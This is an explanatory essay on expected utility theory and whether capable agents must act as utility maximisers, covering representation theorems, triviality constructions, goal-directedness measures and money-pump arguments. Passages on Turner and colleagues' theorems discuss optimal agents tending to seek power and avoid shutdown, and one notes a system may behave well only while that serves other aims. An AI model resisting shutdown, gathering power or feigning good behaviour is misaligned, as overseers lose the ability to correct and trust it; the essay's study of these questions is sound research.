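# Where the utility-maximising model of agency applies and where it fails

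## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises a utility function?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and decision theory, and people who think about artificial intelligence often use it to describe what an agent is. In this account, an agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

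The idea began with gambling. In letters of 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat valued a gamble by its average payout in money. Nicolas Bernoulli later described a coin game that posed a problem for this method. The player wins $2 if the first toss lands heads, and each tail doubles the prize and brings another toss. The average payout is infinite, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each proposed averaging what the money is worth to the player instead, since an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Thoma points out in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that this proposal required an explanation of what "worth to the player" is.

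### From preferences to numbers

The modern answer starts from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or choice-worthy. Preferences alone only rank the options. If a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least, the ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

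Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure the gaps using lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as a raffle ticket or any action with an uncertain result. We can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

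Now take a courier robot that values on-time delivery at 1, late delivery at 0.6 and a lost parcel at 0. On route A the parcel is certain to arrive late. On route B it arrives on time with probability 0.7, and otherwise the robot loses it. The expected utilities are:

- Route A: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- Route B: (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7

So the robot takes route B. It would switch to route A if the chance of getting through on B fell below 0.6. Giving "late" a utility of 0.6 just means that the robot switches at that probability.

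Utilities can be rescaled without changing which action the agent chooses. If an engineer multiplies every utility by 10 and adds 5, route B still has the higher expected utility. In general, if every utility u becomes au + b, with a positive, then every expected utility EU becomes a × EU + b, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1. The order of the actions therefore stays the same. Changing the relative spacing between the outcomes' utilities can change the order of the actions, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same.

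| Scale | On time | Late | Lost | Route A | Route B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |
| Times 10, plus 5 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 12 | B |
| Same order, new spacing | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |

Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and different-sized degrees, and 20°C is not "twice as warm" as 10°C, because the ratio changes when both are converted to Fahrenheit. Likewise, it is meaningless to say that on-time delivery is 1.67 times as good as late delivery for the robot, since the ratio on the second scale is 1.36. The ratio between gaps is the same on both scales, with the step from late to on time two thirds the size of the step from lost to late. The numbers also can't be used to compare two robots, because a second robot with the same 1, 0.6 and 0 might care intensely about parcels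 or hardly at all and still make the same choices.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the example has assumed that the robot ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences can be described this way if and only if they obey four axioms. Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some function.

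*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An investor comparing two similar portfolios can usually meet this requirement. Thoma's counterexample is someone who has lived in Germany all their life and has no view on whether Nebraska would be a better home than Wyoming. That person is not indifferent, because indifference would mean judging the two to be equally good homes.

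*Transitivity* requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it also likes C at least as much as A. A car buyer could violate this by preferring B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. Such a buyer is open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the buyer but together leave the buyer worse off for certain.

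Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so accept a very small chance that a car kills them.

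*Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".

Many people violate Independence, even though it looks harmless in that form. The economist Maurice Allais produced the famous case in the 1950s, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which a ball is drawn from an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. In the first choice, option A pays £1,000 if the ball is green or blue, and option B pays £1,200 only if it is green. In the second, option C pays £1,000 whatever the colour, and option D pays £1,000 if the ball is red, £1,200 if it is green and nothing if it is blue. Many people choose B over A and then C over D, because they do not want to gamble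 with a sure £1,000.

No utility function fits that pair of choices. Set the utility of £0 at 0. Then B beats A only if 0.19 × u(£1,200) is greater than 0.20 × u(£1,000). And C beats D only if u(£1,000) is greater than 0.80 × u(£1,000) + 0.19 × u(£1,200), which rearranges to 0.20 × u(£1,000) being greater than 0.19 × u(£1,200). The two conditions contradict each other. The only difference between the first pair of options and the second is the prize on red, and within each pair that prize is the same, so under independence it should not matter. (Whether the person's fear of regret should count as part of the outcome is a further question, and a large one.)

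In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) states the theorem for any finite set of outcomes: if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique up to replacing u by au + b with a > 0, which is the freedom of scale and zero point in the table. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the axioms has no such function.

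The courier example shows roughly why the axioms suffice. By continuity, each outcome is as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. For "late", that gamble is a 0.6 chance of on time and a 0.4 chance of lost. Suppose a third route, C, is on time half the time and late half the time. By independence, the robot can swap "late" for its equivalent gamble without making the route better or worse. If compound lotteries also reduce to simple ones by the ordinary laws of probability (a technical assumption of the theorem), route C then gives a 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8 chance of on time and a 0.2 chance of lost. That 0.8 is also its expected utility. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

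So far, somebody has had to supply the 0.7 probability that route B is clear. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Savage's agent chooses among acts, and an act pairs each possible state of affairs with an outcome. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella pairs rain with a miserable walk and no rain with a comfortable one. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads more likely, and Savage made this the definition of "more likely". One further axiom ensures that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event the agent bets on, and another ensures that states can be divided finely enough to turn these comparisons into numbers. The robot would assign 0.7 to route B being clear if it were indifferent between staking a prize on that and staking the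 same prize on drawing a red ball from an urn where 70 of the 100 balls are red. If the agent's preferences obey all of Savage's axioms, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. The axioms require the agent to have a very large set of preferences. As Thoma notes, it must rank even an act that brings it great happiness if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

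### Three readings of the model

The theorems connect preferences with numbers but do not specify what the numbers are. People who call an agent a utility maximiser may mean any of three things.

On the as-if reading, a utility function summarises an agent's choices and need not exist inside the agent. The courier's software might consist of a single rule, "take route B if the chance of getting through is above 60 per cent". The utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 would still correctly describe its choices between the two routes, even though nothing in its memory corresponded to them. Economists often understand preference in this way, and Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the practice. People choose by habit, on impulse or after long thought, and researchers have applied the same mathematics to rats and pigeons, so a description that stays neutral about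 mechanism has an advantage. Thoma also offers an argument to people who want decision theory to describe psychology. Everyday explanations cite broad desires, such as wanting some coffee, but the preferences in a decision model attach to much more specific things, such as having coffee in the morning on a day when one is not running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. A coffee drinker is unlikely to have a separate mental attitude to each of these.

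On the mental reading, utilities measure how strongly the agent desires things, probabilities measure how confident it is, and its desires and confidence together cause what it does. Most philosophers who write on decision theory lean this way. David Lewis called the theory, without its frills, "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* says the mental and as-if readings disagree about the direction of explanation. On the mental reading, beliefs and desires explain the preferences, whereas on the as-if reading, the pattern of preferences explains why the agent is assigned those utilities and probabilities.

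On the third, normative reading, maximising expected utility is a standard of rationality that people can fail to meet. A person can meet it without calculating anything, and someone with good rules of thumb may meet it more often than someone who attempts the arithmetic. If utilities are strengths of desire, the standard requires people to do what best serves their desires, given their beliefs. If utilities only summarise preferences, it requires only that those preferences obey the axioms. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, reports the complaint that this weaker standard has too little force because it cannot restrict choice in novel situations.

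### Can the theorems support the stronger readings?

Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorem does not justify the stronger readings. On their view, the fact that an agent's preferences obey the axioms does not show that the agent has particular desires, or that it ought to maximise the expected satisfaction of those desires.

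They start from the point that a thing can be represented as something it is not. A bank machine, for example, can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In a second example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still chooses what keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, but those utilities no longer describe what he wants.

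A construction from *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows the same gap numerically in the courier example. Suppose the robot's real confidence that route B is clear is 0.5, not 0.7, and that outcomes matter more to it when the road is clear, so that all utilities are multiplied by 1.4 if the road is clear and by 0.6 if it is blocked. Route A then scores (0.5 × 0.84) + (0.5 × 0.36) = 0.6, and route B scores 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Both scores are the same as before, as are those of every other act that depends on whether the road is clear. Savage's theorem singles out 0.7 only because Savage assumed that the value of an outcome does not vary with the circumstances in which it occurs. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, concludes more generally that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires.

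Linking the theorem to the mind takes an extra premise, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise faces problems whether it is an empirical claim or true by definition. If it is an empirical claim, it conflicts with evidence that people violate the axioms, both in Allais's problem and in ordinary shopping. Many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Meacham and Weisberg think it doesn't help to say that people approximately maximise, since other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as prospect theory, fit the data better. A still weaker claim, about what people's utilities would be if they did obey the axioms, could not be tested by any evidence. If the premise is instead true by definition, "utility" just means the number the theorem delivers. In that case most people have no utilities at all,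 and anyone who has them maximises automatically.

The normative argument has the same gap. Suppose we ought to obey the axioms, and anyone who obeys them can be represented as a maximiser. It follows that we ought to be representable as maximisers, which is weaker than the claim that we ought to maximise expected utility given our actual desires. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man called Jones, for whom drinking the glass of single malt in front of him has the highest expected utility, but who pours it down the sink. He has broken no rule so far, as long as his behaviour as a whole matches that of some puritanical maximiser. Closing the gap requires the premise that the represented desires are the real ones, which raises the earlier dilemma again.

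The best reply, laid out in Thoma's handbook chapter, is not to rely on the theorem alone. Someone who believes that desires have real strengths can argue directly for maximising expected utility. Thoma reports Richard Pettigrew's argument that if utility covers everything an agent cares about, an uncertain agent should go by its best estimate of the utility it will get. Pettigrew uses a result of Bruno de Finetti's to show that the best estimate is the expectation, because for any other weighted sum there is some expectation that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Another argument appeals to the long run. Over a thousand independent deliveries, route B will almost certainly average close to 0.7 and beat route A. That argument weakens when one loss can end the series. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an investor who keeps staking everything on start-ups that each have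 a 20 per cent chance of paying back tenfold. Each stake doubles the money on average, but after ten rounds the investor is almost certainly bankrupt.

Someone who takes utility to be a summary of preferences can answer instead that the norm was always about coherent preferences. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that normative uses need this behavioural reading, though the mental one is better for description. Meacham and Weisberg anticipated this answer and said that it "gives up the game", because a norm that only requires obeying the axioms can be stated without any theorem. Their logic seems right, but the criticism seems to slightly overstate the loss. The theorem still shows that four separate constraints are together equivalent to following one formula, and J. David Velleman has argued that fitting such a formula makes an agent more intelligible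 to itself and to others, which gives it a reason to fit.

None of these replies restores the inference that Meacham and Weisberg attacked. The normative reading is as strong as the case for the axioms, or for maximising directly, and the theorem adds no support. The mental reading needs evidence about the particular agent. For a robot, this may be easy to get, since a programmer can look in the code for a table of values. Lewis himself defended the mental reading by identifying beliefs and desires with whatever inner states come close enough, and closer than anything else, to playing the roles that common sense gives them in typical people. Elliott thinks this strategy is broadly right, and it doesn't use representation theorems.

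### What the theorem leaves out

Two assumptions usually travel with the model, and neither is part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

One is that the utility function stays fixed. The theorem concerns a single preference ordering and doesn't connect Monday's ordering with Tuesday's. If an operator raises the value of "late" from 0.6 to 0.8 at noon, the courier takes route B in the morning and route A in the afternoon, and it satisfies all four axioms at both times. Anyone who wants to predict the afternoon choice from the morning one has to assume that the function has not changed. Without that assumption the theory is very hard to refute, because a momentary shift in utility could account for any odd choice. Meacham and Weisberg make this complaint about attempts to explain weakness of will as maximisation under altered desires.

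The other assumption is that the function scores world states, which are complete descriptions of how things are at one moment. *Values*, a short reference page on the theory of agents, describes this as the canonical way to represent what an agent is trying to achieve, and as an idealisation that most real agents will not match. The theorem allows outcomes to be anything the agent has preferences about. Levine takes them to be whole histories, which are full sequences of states and actions (Levine also includes observations).

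Suppose the courier robot makes two deliveries that end in exactly the same state, with the parcel on the doorstep at 2.55 and the robot back at the depot with half its battery left. On one trip it stopped at every red light. On the other it ran three, and no trace of this remains. A function that scores only the final state must give both trips the same score, but a function that scores histories can give the second trip a lower score. A function that scores only the final state can't even penalise lateness unless that state includes a clock and a record of the deadline.

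Any function on states yields a function on histories, for instance by scoring the last state or adding up the scores along the way, but not every function on histories comes from a function on states. In a toy world with 10 states and 4 actions, a function on states consists of 10 numbers. Over 20 steps, with one state and one action at each, that world has 40²⁰ possible histories, about 10³², and a function on histories can assign a separate number to each.

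## Can every behaviour be described as utility maximisation?

If a utility function can assign a separate value to every possible history, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other history. The system is a perfect maximiser of this function because it produced the only history with utility 1.

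Even a rock can be described as maximising utility. If it lies in a field for a year, it maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly that year in the field and 0 to everything else. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues more generally that any observed history is consistent with coherent preferences, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

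The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, applies the construction to a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less in total. If the process can end early, the utility function needs a small repair. Suppose a robot's policy drives it off a ledge at step 3 of a possible 10. It scores 3, but a robot that swerved at step 3 and then followed the policy would score 9. The repair is to give 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy as well, which reduces the swerving robot's score to 2.

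Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility, and nobody can exploit either of them, but neither seems to be trying to achieve anything. Shah was answering an argument about AI risk. According to that argument, a very capable AI will have no inconsistencies that people can detect, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. The twitching robot looks like one too, so the argument needs a further premise about what the AI's utility function is like. Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitcher, but points out that this is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the theorem. (Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the pressure to be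 coherent still pushes agents towards having goals, which is a question about how agents change over time.)

The theorem's four axioms rule out little behaviour. Most of them concern lotteries, and in a world without chance, as Shah notes, the axioms only require transitive preferences over outcomes. A ranking with the actual history at the top satisfies that. Where there is chance, the axioms may still rule out little if we are free to redescribe the outcomes. In the example of Allais's urn, the usual choices contradicted each other because winning nothing had the same utility in both. Suppose we treat winning nothing after turning down a sure £1,000 as a separate, worse outcome. If its utility is −1, and the other utilities are 0 for winning nothing, 1 for £1,000 and 1.1 for £1,200, then B has a higher expected utility than A (0.209 to 0.2) and C has a higher expected utility than D (1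 to 0.999), so the usual choices no longer contradict each other.

Philosophers make a general version of this complaint. The book chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* traces the problem to the refusal, common among followers of David Hume, to limit what people may want for its own sake. Without such limits, we can explain any behaviour by assigning the person a suitable final end, so the theory applies to everyone but is empty. Adding limits gives the theory content, because some behaviour then counts as irrational, but the theory no longer covers everything. The chapter reports that some economists find this too obvious to need arguing, because they meant the theory only for consumers in free markets. It agrees with them about the scope and criticises moral philosophers who borrow the model as a foundation for ethics.

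### What gives the model content

A defender can reply that the model has testable content in the cases where people use it. There are infinitely many lotteries over the courier robot's three outcomes (on time, late and lost), and the single number 0.6 determines the robot's choice between any two of them. We can measure that number with one series of choices and check it against others, so the robot's later choices could prove us wrong. Shah's function can't be tested this way, because it only records the policy's action at each point where the robot might have to decide. A robot that makes ten two-way choices in a row has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such points, and someone who knows the actions at half of them can't infer the actions at the other half.

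So to give the model content, we have to limit which utility functions are allowed before looking at the behaviour. One way is to limit what utility can depend on. Suppose the courier's utility may depend only on whether the parcel arrives and how much charge is left in the battery, with more charge always better. A robot that circles the block six times before delivering then makes a mistake, because the direct route would also deliver the parcel and would leave more charge. The twitching robot also fails, because twitching only drains the battery. Arguments that inconsistent agents lose money also rely on a resource that is always better to have more of.

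Restricting utility functions to world states doesn't by itself rule out trivial cases. A rock that rolls into a valley still maximises a function that gives 1 to every state with the rock on the valley floor. A function that gives all states the same value makes every action optimal. The battery example avoids both problems because it fixes in advance which direction counts as better.

Another restriction is smoothness, which means that small changes in an outcome make only small changes in its utility. Suppose the second of Allais's choices had used a prize of £1,000.01 instead of £1,000. If utility can jump between those two sums, the usual choices no longer conflict. A smooth function has to give the two sums almost the same utility, so it can fit both choices only if the person was almost indifferent each time. Smoothness suits money and fuel, but it would be a poor general requirement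 because some clear goals depend on a threshold. For a candidate who only wants to win an election, an extra vote makes no difference unless it changes the result.

We can also require the description to be short. On this view, it makes sense to say that a system has a goal only if describing the goal and the system's world model (its representation of how the world works) takes less space than listing its behaviour directly. A table of a chess program's moves in every position would be far too long to write down, but the rules of chess and the aim of checkmate fit on a few pages and predict a strong program's play fairly well. For the twitching robot, adding "it wants to twitch" to "it twitches" makes the description longer without predicting anything more.

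If "bare behaviour" means the shortest program that produces the behaviour, the goal and world model can never be much shorter, because a program that stores them and works out the best action also produces the behaviour. The comparison in this proposal is therefore only useful if bare behaviour means something more limited, such as a table or a list of reflexes, and somebody has to decide which.

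### Power-seeking and the choice of domain

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorem that draws a substantive prediction from a restricted domain. The researchers wanted to know whether very capable agents would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals were, or whether that worry comes from imagining machines as people.

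Their setting is a finite Markov decision process, a model world with a fixed list of states and actions, where the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent sees its current state and follows an optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate between 0 and 1 controls how much later rewards count. The main results concern the limit as this rate approaches 1, where only the long-run average reward matters.

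Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. They calculate this by taking the most reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards, leaving out the reward for the state itself, averaging over many reward functions, and rescaling the result. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

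They also had to define "most reward functions", since there are infinitely many. They take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each option optimal. For example, suppose a robot can stay at the depot, drive to the hall or the street and park there, or switch itself off for good. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of those, so in the other 18 the robot does best by staying on.

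The general theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another (and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes), then at least as many shuffled rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Agents maximising average reward therefore tend not to end up staying for ever in any particular state, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

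The result depends on assigning utilities to states. Suppose instead that we assign them to whole histories, including the actions, in a world without chance. The robot presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. At the first step, the left button switches it off for good and the right button sends it out. In the formal model, a switched-off robot can still act, but its actions have no effect, so 512 histories begin with each button. If we assign 1,024 different utilities to these histories at random, the best history begins with the off button half of the time, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. It returns if the histories record only states, because then switching off leads to one history and going out can lead to as many as 512.

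Someone who expects a capable AI to seek power has to assume both that it maximises some utility function and that this utility depends mostly on what happens in the world, not on the details of the AI's own actions. The second assumption is reasonable for many useful machines, because people usually build machines to get results, but it has to be based on evidence about training or design.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the theorem. The vote counts every shuffled reward equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. The action that leads to more power also isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small example with random rewards, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal only a third of the time. Finally, the theorem assumes optimal agents, and real agents are rarely optimal. A sequel,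 *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), removes this last restriction by extending the results to many other decision procedures, provided that changing their inputs can redirect them from one outcome to another. A procedure that ranks options by expected utility meets this condition, since we can swap the utilities of two outcomes, but the twitching robot doesn't, because no setting would make it pursue anything else.

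### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the system is good at getting what it wants. People often aren't, and this makes their goals much harder to infer. A commuter who misses the same train every morning may want to catch it but plan badly, or may plan well and want to miss it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is severe. They assume that the observer has full knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. The observer must split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness.

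Any reward function fits a person's behaviour, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs what the person does anyway. This is a problem for a machine that tries to help the person because, whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues.

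Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing, and find that it favours the wrong answers. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

| What the person values | How the person plans |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing: every action is worth 0 | Does what they in fact do, whatever the reward |
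| Doing exactly what they do: the actual action is worth 1, all others 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding what they do: the actual action is worth −1, all others 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The middle row repeats the triviality construction. A program for any of these rows needs only the shortest description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. No rival can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward function also produces the behaviour. If we reverse the sign of a sensible reward function and reverse the planner as well, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the commuter likes the train or hates it.

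Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would consider sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate planner has to include every human bias at its actual strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a planner would need to include the size of that effect for each kind of product. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds when a researcher argues with them. These comparisons of complexity depend on the programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible explanation was one character long. The proofs assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems fair.

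People do infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions that don't come from observation. If the commuter swears when the doors close, most of us infer that missing the train was a mistake. That inference assumes that swearing signals frustrated desire, but a sufficiently strange planner could produce the swearing too.

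Despite this limit, the simplicity requirement is still useful if we hold the planner fixed. For example, if we assume that a chess program is close to rational, "it plays to win" can be a simpler explanation of its behaviour than a table of moves. Researchers who infer rewards from human behaviour often make a looser assumption about the planner, which is that people make random errors but choose better actions more often. This works when the errors are random, but fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

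Even a perfectly rational agent's choices fit more than one combination of goal and world model. The courier's choices, for example, fitted a confidence of either 0.7 or 0.5 that route B was clear. If we know the agent's utility function, its choices can reveal its world model. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden factor determines which one works. Suppose treatment A can cure only type 1 patients, treatment B can cure only type 2 patients, and the agent switches from B to A once the chance of type 1 passes 40 per cent. If we know that the agent values all cures equally, we can infer that it thinks A is 1.5 times as effective on type 1 patients as B is on type 2 patients, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1.

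Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that applies this trick to one-off decisions. If an agent has a known utility function and chooses optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, we can use the points at which its choices switch to work out its whole causal model of the parts of the world that affect its utility. If its choices are only close to optimal, the model we recover is approximately right.

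### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to use these restrictions to quantify how goal-directed a system is. Most of their measures compare a prediction of the system's behaviour that assumes a goal with one that doesn't.

According to Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Orseau and colleagues (2018) calculate the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". They use a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Suppose the two descriptions are equally likely at first. If the observed path has a probability of 0.02 under the agent description and 0.005 under the device description, the probability that the system is an agent rises to 0.02 / 0.025, or 80 per cent. The method relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, according to which whether something has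 goals depends only on how well we can predict it by assuming that it does. Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better we can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues a goal with some random error than by guessing uniformly. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two actions and picks the one that serves the proposed goal 90 per cent of the time. A prediction that allows for that much error beats a coin flip by about 0.53 bits per choice. A robot that always served the goal would score 1 bit, and one that served it half the time would score 0. But if the goal can be simply to perform a particular action, a robot that always twitches also scores 1 bit. So we have to measure goal-directedness relative to particular utility functions, or to particular variables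 that the goal might concern.

Xu and Rivera's own measure doesn't require guessing the system's goal. They generate some policies at random, and others by drawing a random reward function and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under the reward-based method to its probability under the random one. Since that ratio is hard to calculate, they estimate it by training a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. They tested this on 10,000 decision processes with 10 states and 4 actions each. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state, followed by how many other states the agent could reach. Policies that scored as goal-directed kept the agent in the same state less and let it reach more states, as Turner and colleagues' theorems would suggest.

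That agreement is encouraging, but a guard robot whose whole purpose is to stand in a doorway would wrongly look undirected, because few random rewards make standing still the best policy. To recognise the guard's goal, we would have to move it away and see whether it came back. Levine uses this kind of intervention to show how little a thermostat understands. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat cools the room further whenever the temperature drops. We would have much better reason to say that an agent was pursuing warmth if it kept the room warm after many such rewirings.

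*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside the system. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The triviality construction partly supports the paper's conclusion about measurement, since behaviour alone doesn't determine which utility functions to allow. The score still seems objective enough for many purposes, because two researchers who agree on the allowed functions and on the rival description will calculate the same one, and can check whether it predicts what the system does next.

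Other researchers look for additional evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour is weaker evidence of a system's aims as the system becomes more capable, because a system with other aims may behave well when doing so serves them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) used American case law and philosophical writing on intent to design a test of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. To judge purpose, assessors check whether a system keeps the same goal when its instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to divert it. A system at the lowest level only reacts and has no representation of a goal. The twitching robot would presumably belong there, however well a utility function fits its movements.

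## Must a capable agent come to act like a utility maximiser?

The measures above apply to a particular system whose behaviour somebody can observe. A well-known argument tries to predict how capable agents will behave before anyone has built them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first sketched it in 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in 2015 and returned to it in 2019. It has two premises and a conclusion:

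1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility will, in some situations, make a series of choices that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not make such choices.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

The second premise assumes that a sure loss is a flaw that designers, competitors and the agent itself all have reasons to remove. People who use the argument often add that maximisers will gather resources and resist shutdown. That claim needs further assumptions about what the utility function assigns value to, as the example of the twitching robot showed.

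### The money pump

The first premise is most convincing for an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige costs only $500, but prefers C to A, because a difference of $1,000 is a lot of money. They start with contract A, and the dean hints that a better one is available for a small bribe.

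| Trade | Why the academic accepts | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A for C | Much higher salary | $20 |
| C for B | More prestige for slightly less money | $40 |
| B for A | More prestige for slightly less money | $60 |

The academic now has the original contract again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. The example assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a small sum to get the one they prefer.

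An academic who knows in advance that the dean will make exactly these three offers can avoid being exploited by reasoning backwards. They would pay to swap B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A and less money, which they like less than C. They therefore make the first trade and stop, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A.

Gustafsson shows that this kind of foresight fails when the offers come in a different order. Suppose the dean first asks for $20 to leave the academic alone with contract A. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if they refuse that too, C in exchange for A. The academic would accept C at the last step, so they would accept B to avoid ending up with C. Refusing to pay the $20 would therefore leave them with B, and they would rather have A, even with $20 less. Foresight thus leads them to pay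 to keep a contract they already had. With a longer series of offers, the total can exceed $1 million.

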